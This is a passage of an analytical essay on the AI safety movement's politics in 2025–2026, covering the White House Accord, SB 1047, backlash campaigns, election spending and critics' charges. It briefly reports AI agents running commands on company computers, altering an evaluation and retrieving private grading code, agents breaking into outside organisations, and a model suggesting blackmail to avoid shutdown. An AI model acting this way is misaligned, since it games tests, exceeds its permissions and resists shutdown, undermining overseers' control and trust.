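The companies' interests help explain why the measures are so weak. Between May and June, the period for government access shrank from 90 days to 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who attributes the delay in signing to pressure from the industry, including Sacks. A company facing lawsuits, state laws and frightened customers gains from a public promise that it can interpret for itself. Companies gained in the same way in 2023, when 15 of them made voluntary commitments to Biden,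 according to The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The administration would probably have avoided binding rules even without this pressure. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that on the day of the accord the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

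The incidents probably best explain why the accord came in September 2026. The companies' interests do not explain the timing, since they would have liked to regulate themselves in 2025 too. The companies also wanted different things. Amodei had been arguing for slower development, and the accord was less than he wanted. The advocates' earlier work mattered because officials in a hurry tend to use what already exists, which by 2026 included METR and other outside evaluators, several of which the movement had founded or funded.

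### "Have we already lost?"

In April 2026, after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic but before the summer's incidents, a LessWrong writer asked whether the movement had passed the point of no return. *Have we already lost?* (2026) begins with the plan that the author thinks the movement was following in 2024. Companies would promise to stop building more powerful models if tests found dangerous abilities that they couldn't yet handle. This would give researchers time to get moderately capable AI systems to help them solve alignment. Somebody would then turn the results into technical and political solutions, though many people simply hoped to "wing it" at that stage. A commenter objected that this was the plan of one research centre in Berkeley, and that other people had been trying other things.

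The author had helped to set out the idea of such promises but now doubted that they would hold. Most companies had adopted weaker versions than Anthropic's, Anthropic had loosened its own, and xAI had plausibly broken its policy already. AI was improving quickly, and the most ambitious technical research had not paid off. The Trump administration openly opposed "AI safety" and had undone many of the policies the author had counted as progress. *Have we already lost?* also argues that most of the field's talent now works at Anthropic, so the community "does not really have an independent existence" outside it. One reader called this an exaggeration, and another thought it plausible for technical research but false for policy.

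*Have we already lost?* still answers no. It argues that fast progress had helped, because people are more reasonable about concrete dangers than about abstract arguments. It adds that the American public was suspicious of AI, government testing institutes had survived, and the improvised methods for aligning models had worked better than some people expected. As evidence that the methods were working, it mentions that nobody had yet seen models deliberately sabotage the work of an AI company. That evidence weakened about three months later, in July, when, by OpenAI's account, five of its agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code.

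The accord supports the author's remark about concrete dangers and contradicts the gloomier view that nothing useful could come from this administration. What it means for the author's doubts about voluntary promises is less clear, because those doubts concerned promises that each company made alone. Six competitors have now made the same promise on the same timetable, so none of them has to fall behind by keeping it. But the promises in the 2024 plan were supposed to halt development when a model became too dangerous, and the accord doesn't require anybody to stop. An auditor could find serious faults, and the company would only have to get them fixed on a schedule it chose.

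The movement is also vulnerable because it depends on Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum justifying the blacklisting, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines. Anthropic is therefore discussing its safety promises with an official who has argued in writing that the government can't trust the company.

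## Who organised against the movement, and are their charges sound?

The AI safety movement's opponents include venture capitalists, AI companies, Trump administration officials, socialists and researchers who study discrimination by algorithms. They agree on very little besides their opposition to the movement. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, tried to explain the hostility with three claims about power in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024).

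Ngo's first claim is that the movement is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, tries to keep some research and models secret, and favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants. Ngo accepts that nobody gets anything done without some power, but he thinks the movement goes further than most advocacy groups. Its members start from the result they want and work backwards, and power helps with almost any result. Many also believe that the rest of the world won't act until it is too late. (Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis makes much the same prediction about machines.)

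He also claims that people defend themselves against groups like this. Outsiders can't easily check anyone's motives, so they judge a proposal partly by who would gain power from it, even when the arguments for it are good. Ngo's examples of the resulting backlash include criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism, and a movement that wants faster AI development and models that anyone can download.

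Ngo's third claim is that the contest will get fiercer as AI matters more, because people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in. He advised the movement to work more on informing the public and on preventing anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He also warned people against thinking it is their job to ensure that AI goes well, because those who think so are tempted to control everybody else, and to seek even more control when that provokes a backlash.

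One reply is that AI companies seek far more power than the movement does. Compact's *How Trump Can Save the Future*, by a conservative who opposed the ban on state AI laws, mocks the industry's belief that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down, and describes this force as mostly parents, child-safety advocates and state lawmakers with few resources. Ngo agrees that the companies seek power, and says he left them out largely because everybody expects it of them. The companies do seek far more power, but that doesn't refute his claim about how outsiders react to the movement.

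Another reader later gave Ngo's essay a score of zero. He argued that any issue that becomes prominent in American politics also becomes partisan, and that the movement could have done little about this, however modestly it behaved.

### The fight over SB 1047

When Ngo wrote, the movement was already in its first big fight over a binding law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and a progressive nonprofit that wanted the state to build a public computing cluster.

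The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describe its main duties. Developers would have had to

- assess the risk of catastrophic harm and follow a written safety and security protocol;
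- be able to shut down any model they directly controlled;
- undergo an audit every year;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

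Wiener argued that the bill only wrote into law promises that the large companies had already made. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, and Anthropic cautiously supported it after lawmakers adopted some of the company's suggestions. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it.

Much of the argument was about open models, which anyone can download and alter. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li wrote that the shutdown duty would devastate open-source AI. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who told the supporters' side on Astral Codex Ten using anonymous sources, calls this false and notes that Andreessen Horowitz had backed Li's start-up. Alexander is right about the final text, because the duty didn't extend to copies on other people's computers, which a company doesn't control. But a person who altered a model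 took over the legal duties only if they spent at least $10 million on it. The original developer stayed responsible for cheaper alterations, so companies that publish their models, such as Meta, had reason to worry. Supporters thought this was reasonable because a terrorist group that adapts a published model to make a weapon won't obey Californian regulations, so the only company the state can usefully regulate is the one that built the model.

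Each side also accused the other of misleading the public. Opponents published a poll with loaded wording. Supporters responded with a poll that people from both sides had written together, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

SB 1047 passed the California Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

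Alexander doubts that anybody held this view, since most opponents wanted smaller models left alone. He suspects that Newsom was returning favours to wealthy allies such as the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall election. Alexander is guessing about the motive, but Newsom's stated reason looks weak anyway, because a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold. SB 53 differs from the earlier bill mainly in having no audits, no shutdown duty and much smaller penalties, so the earlier bill's stricter terms on these points were probably what mattered in the veto.

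After the veto, some supporters talked about allying with unions and other critics of technology to pass a harsher bill. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the original, asked them to split the original into smaller pieces instead, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules. SB 53 contains the last two.

The companies also put pressure on the movement's organisations. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025) reports that OpenAI sent subpoenas to several safety nonprofits, including the youth group now called Encode. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company found it suspicious that several groups had opposed its restructuring at the same time.

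### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained new models at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He had left OpenAI earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He now said he didn't want to take part in an industry-wide rush to build AI that improves itself. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in *Scoop*, an Axios interview (Mills, 2026). The interview also reports that he gave up his Anthropic shares to leave.

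Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Coxon's posts had more than 170 million views within three weeks. In those weeks, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk all endorsed finding ways to pace AI development.

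According to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trump responded that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". He told Nvidia's chief executive that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. His officials focused more narrowly on the movement's ideology. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the Pentagon official Emil Michael said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) adds that David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Shyam Sankar, a senior executive at the military software company Palantir, compared effective altruists to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026).

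According to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), opponents of regulation attacked effective altruism in the hope of discrediting a much wider public anxiety about AI before it led to laws. Effective altruists are easy to caricature because about 70% lean left and most are young, white, male and highly educated. But the campaign didn't stop the administration from adopting some of the movement's ideas. Two weeks after the Pentagon's post, Trump signed the White House Accord.

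The episode partly supports the reader who scored Ngo's essay at zero. The attacks came after a series of accidents and a resignation, none of which were attempts by the movement to gain power. But the attackers talked constantly about the movement's money and connections, as one would expect if Ngo's second claim were right.

### Who spread the attacks?

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, and sorted those from dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack. These include claims that effective altruism is a doomer cult, that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that nobody should trust METR. All nine became much more common right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or industry-funded political groups, although some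 had no known links and a few were on the left.

Johnston's analysis identifies who was loudest, but it can't show that they coordinated, because posts would also have risen if people had reacted separately to the same news. Johnston looked for accounts that were pushing this message, so we also can't use his sample to estimate how much of the general hostility came from the industry. He isn't neutral, since his publication, Model Republic, has ties to The Midas Project, which campaigns to hold AI companies to account.

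The evidence of paid promotion is a little stronger. In January Johnston noticed that more than a dozen conservative influencers had published suspiciously similar posts against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. In November Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concluded that companies or political groups had probably paid over 80 influencers to promote articles that mostly favoured the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the influencers disclosed nothing. One labelled a post as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Greg Brockman of OpenAI and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

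The movement's opponents have also published investigations. Justin Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026), in the conservative student paper the Stanford Review, claims that effective altruists planned a campaign for a slowdown and used the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation to advance it. Its evidence is shared donors, previous jobs and accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, and some of it is poor.

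The article connects Page Hedley, who helped to organise the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, to Sam Bankman-Fried's money through the donor adviser Longview. But Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, after Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed in 2022. The article also says that two congressmen accepted donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, and the lists the article cites combine gifts from a company's employees and its political committee. Many of the people who campaign for AI safety do know each other and share funders, but the Hugging Face attack still happened, and OpenAI itself disclosed it.

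### Election money

Both sides spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The industry's main network, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Conway. It wants a single federal AI law to override state laws. The safety side's main network is Public First, whose largest known donor is Anthropic. The funding figure is from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

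| Money in the 2026 elections | Amount |
|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz to Leading the Future | $25 million each |
| Greg and Anna Brockman to Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Anthropic to Public First Action | $40 million |
| Spending by industry super PACs up to 6 November | $27.9 million |
| Spending by safety and populist super PACs up to 6 November | $44.4 million |

The last row combines two groups with different aims. The populists, whose donors include teachers' unions and technology workers, mainly object to who controls AI and want politicians to be afraid to take the industry's money.

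Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who said the industry seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman". He lost his primary, but the winner also favours strict federal regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested, and that Conway regretted donating.

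In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Public First's Democrats won, while most of its Republicans lost. One of the winners was Scott Wiener, who took Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, so it is hard to tell how much the money mattered. The figures do show that the movement is not a poor underdog in elections, at least as long as Anthropic funds it.

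### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

This charge comes mainly from people who study harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests, biased medical software and fake pornography. In 2023 the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader version of the charge. They trace the movement's ideas to early twentieth-century eugenics, through transhumanism and other movements that sought to improve the human species. They argue that the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction both serve to justify building superintelligence, and that the movement gives little weight to people harmed by existing systems.

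The origins of the movement's ideas are a fair reason to ask whose losses it regards as catastrophic, but they can't show whether a machine could escape human control. Some of the movement's leaders have also said things that critics can use. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

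The charge that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from immediate harms can be tested as a claim about public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI catastrophe, immediate harms or benefits, or read nothing, and then rated various risks. The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably lower concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result, but the third and largest experiment found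 no such drop.

But five headlines can't show how years of lobbying and grants affect institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle how the two kinds of risk compete for funding, experts and regulators' attention.

*Whose Safety?* has some evidence on this from 69,290 papers at ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The share of ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% while their number almost quadrupled, so safety research grew without shrinking ethics research overall. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about scheming and deception, controlling AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. Fear of extinction may have attracted people to the field, but most of them publish on other subjects.

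More worryingly, most of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish don't oblige them to act on discrimination, however severe, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do address it. The frameworks cover dangers from weapons, hacking and loss of control. This gap matters because California and New York now require such frameworks. But it doesn't prove that the movement caused the neglect, because companies may have their own reasons for avoiding promises about discrimination.

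*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to immediate problems held up or grew while people argued about extinction, and calls the charge that this debate is a distraction largely unsupported. Lawmakers have not forgotten present harms either. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a large wave of state policy on matters such as chatbots that harm children.

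Greenwood (2026) makes a different complaint, about expertise, in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. He imagines a country that ignores aviation engineers and pays bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that fly drones. The comparison was dated when it appeared, two months after AI agents broke into a real company. But the complaint about hiring is reasonable, because people with long experience of preventing accidents in other industries would be useful whichever risks turn out to be worst.

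The two camps rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that over 80% of research collaborations stay inside one camp, and 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the two. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) recommends starting with problems both sides already care about.

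### Do safety rules protect large companies from rivals?

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies which call for regulation often help to write it, and so "convert public fears into private moats". This can happen without corruption. A rule that costs every company $5 million a year will barely affect OpenAI, but it may force a start-up to close. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which favours strong oversight, accepts that heavy costs could leave only large companies able to comply. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a strategy of regulatory capture.

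The bills the movement backed try to avoid the problem. A typical start-up falls far below both SB 1047's threshold for training costs and SB 53's threshold for revenue. Alexander also points out that OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which would be strange if they were behind it.

That is good evidence about SB 1047, but it doesn't fully refute the charge. A company can oppose a strict state law and still welcome a mild federal one that replaces it, which is roughly what Leading the Future was asking for. SB 1047 would also have exposed developers of open models to a risk that companies with closed models could avoid.

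Events since 2025 suggest that large companies have gained more from few rules than from many. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how companies and governments use competition between nations to justify dropping safety oversight. Where companies have helped to shape the rules, as they did with the White House Accord, the result has been promises with no penalty for breaking them. Such promises do little to harm small rivals or restrain large companies.

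### Do donor-paid staff distort public decisions?

Open Philanthropy helped pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and for research at RAND, whose staff gave drafts for Biden's executive order to the White House. Critics say this let a few rich people influence public decisions without anyone voting for it.

A senator's office with a small budget will tend to rely on the one expert it gets for free. If most free experts come from fellowship programmes whose funder worries about catastrophe, senators will hear more about catastrophe than about, say, automated decisions on welfare payments. This can happen even if the programmes are honest and each fellow gives sincere advice without taking orders.

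However, nobody has publicly traced a provision in a bill to a fellow, and the White House left out RAND's strongest proposals, so officials evidently used their own judgement. Other donors and industries also supply Washington with people and ideas, and Sacks was himself a venture capitalist when he became Trump's adviser. The practice is therefore common and its effects limited, but it may still be harmful, and the public learned how many of the fellows had the same funder only because a reporter looked into it.

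The Foundation for Freedom Online's partisan report *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) portrays AI safety as a new form of the "censorship industry". Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who once suggested ways to limit the reach of Trump's Facebook posts and later advised OpenAI on letting the public help set rules for AI. The report doesn't connect his Facebook proposals to any test of a dangerous model. It also objects that METR's chief executive favours open borders, which has no bearing on METR's measurements. And it says that RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government, which would make RAND less dependent on private donors. But the report is right that some investors in AI companies also fund the organisations that assess those companies, and it is reasonable to question that arrangement.

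The left makes a similar complaint. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that money supposedly meant for distant strangers increasingly goes to other effective altruists. It mentions that the fundraising body Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud for her part in the FTX collapse. In 2024 Jacobin sympathised with SB 1047's supporters and described the fight over the bill as "capitalism versus humanity", so it seems to object more to the donors than to the policy.

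### Is the movement too close to Anthropic?

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published on the day Anthropic listed its shares, argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and that "humanists" should take the lead. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) predicts that the share sale will bring billions of dollars to effective altruism, and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". That description goes too far, since neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, according to Scribner.

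Still, the movement now has extensive financial ties to Anthropic. The company employs much of the field's talent, its founders and staff may soon be among the field's largest donors, and it is the main funder of Public First. People with these ties may go easy on the company without being dishonest, because they may find its arguments more persuasive than an outsider would.

During the fight over SB 1047, critics said that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had a conflict of interest because he owned shares in an AI company. According to Alexander, he then gave away about $20 million worth of them. Coxon also gave up his shares. Few institutions could remove their conflicts of interest this way, because they would have to refuse most of the new money.

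There is also evidence that the movement is independent of Anthropic. Hubinger contradicted the company's optimists in public and still works there. MIRI wants the whole industry to stop, including Anthropic, and Ngo has accused Amodei of helping to create the race. Public First spent $3 million to help elect Wiener, although Anthropic had supported his bill only after lawmakers amended it.

Still, this is the best supported of the four charges. Anthropic has backed rules it can comply with, and so far its political money has gone to candidates who want such rules. A law that forced Anthropic to stop training its next model would be a much harder test, because groups that depend on its money would have to decide whether to campaign for the law.

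## Has the general public become a fourth audience?

A law that the AI companies oppose will need support from people who don't depend on those companies for money, and that includes nearly all voters. The movement made little effort to reach voters for most of its history, but part of it has tried since 2023 and has tried much harder since 2025.

### Why advocates kept quiet

Advocates were afraid of looking like cranks. When the British campaign group ControlAI was preparing to approach politicians, many policy experts warned that extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation were too far outside respectable debate, and some recommended raising "current issues" instead (Alfour, 2026, *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*).

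They also feared setting off a race, because anyone who warns the public that a technology may soon be powerful enough to end the world also tells investors that it may soon be very powerful. Transformer argues that events have justified this fear, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was part of the reason OpenAI was founded.

Anyone who needed votes from both parties had another reason for caution, because a popular cause can become one party's cause, as climate change did in the United States. This may have begun to happen with AI risk. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Trump's officials were attacking "doomers" that month, so they may have contributed more to the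 gap than the advocates did.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, still argues against a mass movement. He expects a campaign that takes up everybody's complaints about AI to end up dropping the risk of extinction, because people turn out for child safety or a halt to data centres. He thinks the movement's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could lose both. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replies that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the groups that organise will shape the result.

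### Letters, protests and paid videos

The Future of Life Institute made the first big public appeal on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, it asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No company paused, and Musk founded xAI the same year. But the letter got AI risk into newspapers around the world, two months before the researchers' statement on extinction.

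Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in Time magazine that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore, knew nothing about AI when he came across the article. He now runs a nonprofit that explains the risk of extinction to ordinary people.

PauseAI, a protest group, started in the Netherlands in 2023 and later gained an American branch. Protests have stayed small. Transformer estimated that Stop the AI Race, a protest held in San Francisco in March 2026, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The protesters wanted chief executives to promise to pause AI development if everyone else did too. One sign, which passers-by probably did not understand, alluded to the OpenAI board's complaint that Sam Altman had not been "consistently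 candid".

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at that protest. In September 2025, he and Yudkowsky had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. This was a large change for MIRI, which had long regarded mass persuasion as a distraction.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The second condition would give the public a veto over the technology, which neither of the 2023 statements had proposed.

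Advocates also began to pay people who already had an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. An episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship trains established creators for eight weeks and requires 60% of their posts during that time to be about AI's effects on society.

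Views are a poor measure of persuasion. Hank Green, who made the SciShow deal, says he leans towards the view that it is "silly to think AI would kill us". Chasing views also encourages exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video on an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Leicht's worry about credibility looks reasonable here, even though the detail was real.

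### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI began to contact British lawmakers in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. Its method has three steps.

1. **Attention:** staff send politicians unsolicited emails, and buy advertisements to reach everybody else.
2. **Information:** they meet the politician and explain superintelligence and the risk of extinction without softening either.
3. **A request to act:** they ask the politician to support a public statement, and later to speak in debates or propose legislation.

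Alfour, who devised the plan, reports that by February 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and 112 had backed the campaign. He thinks most AI policy organisations have misunderstood their problem. In his experience most politicians had never heard the argument, but these organisations behave as if politicians had heard it and needed careful persuasion, so they worry about respectability.

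lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counts 125 signatories by 5 May, after work by about three full-time parliamentary staff. The assessment comes from members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. About half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting, while others signed without one. Only 93 of the 125 sat in the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the two houses, so ControlAI had won over fewer than 50 of the 650 members of the House of Commons. The rest belonged to the devolved legislatures.

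ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* says that support became easier to win after the first 40 or 50 signatures, because supporters introduced their colleagues. That may not have lasted, since the total rose by only 13 between February and May, and Fortune (2026) still put it at "more than 125" at the end of July.

The statement is also milder than the briefings. It cites Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads who have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and says superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Its request is that the government keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A politician can sign without expecting extinction or asking for a ban.

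Some supporters have gone further. In March 2026 MPs from several parties proposed an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system in an emergency. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law.

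Alfour's figures refute the prediction that politicians would refuse to listen. They are much weaker evidence against working quietly with insiders, because an ordinary MP risks little by signing a statement, and in Britain ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza found records of at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

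Insiders can win a rule quickly, but they need public support to defend it. The quiet approach had already helped to produce the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order, but few voters knew about it, so Trump could revoke it without upsetting anyone whose support he needed.

Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign, which started in 2005, shows what public pressure can do. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits those emails with only five to ten of ControlAI's signatures. So far, ControlAI has mostly persuaded politicians directly, with a little help from the public.

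### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. (Within two days police arrested two other people for shooting at the house. They reportedly had no connection to him.)

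PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and other people in AI safety also quickly condemned it. Many people outside the field were delighted, and some asked on Instagram where they could contribute to bail. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

Lehane had an interest in discrediting his company's critics, but the charge deserves an answer. A person who really believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that violence is justified, even if everyone who taught him the argument rejects violence. Some advocates have also been careless. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted ways with him about two weeks later over clips in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he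 regretted the words.

Transformer answers that climate activists have talked about existential stakes for decades without much violence against oil executives, and that political organising gives angry people something better to do. The comparison is helpful, but climate campaigners rarely say that one company's next product could kill everyone. One case, in which much of the evidence is still allegation, can't settle whether public warnings make attacks more likely. But it does give advocates a strong reason to offer frightened people something lawful and useful to do.

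### What did the polls ask?

American polls seem to differ widely on how many people fear AI, but much of the difference comes from the questions. Bullfinch Group asked about dangerous uses of AI in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the campaign group Demand Progress published. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about AI in daily life. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include questions about human survival.

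| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullfinch Group, September 2025 | 2,000 adults | Could AI be used dangerously in the next few years, for instance to develop weapons or blackmail users? | 63% yes |
| Jain, May to June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 52% more concerned |
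| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Neither result shows how many people fear extinction. Bullfinch Group's examples concern misuse and probably encouraged people to say yes, while Pew's question covers everything from lost jobs to bad customer service.

The other two results, 27% and 73%, came less than four months apart. In between, AI agents broke into outside organisations and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so some people probably became more worried. But somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be "very concerned" about it and still say that it isn't likely. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing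 specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction last among its worries about AI.

The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 haven't visibly changed how the public feels about AI. In Pew Research Center's yearly surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

Many more Americans support restraints on AI than fear it will cause human extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the October poll described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.

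Few people treat this as a reason to vote for anyone. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. 25% thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, while about 2% thought it likely and listed AI. People who answered "likely" may not have meant it very seriously, or they may see no party worth voting for on the issue. The October poll found little confidence in either party's handling of AI.

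### Votes and decisions

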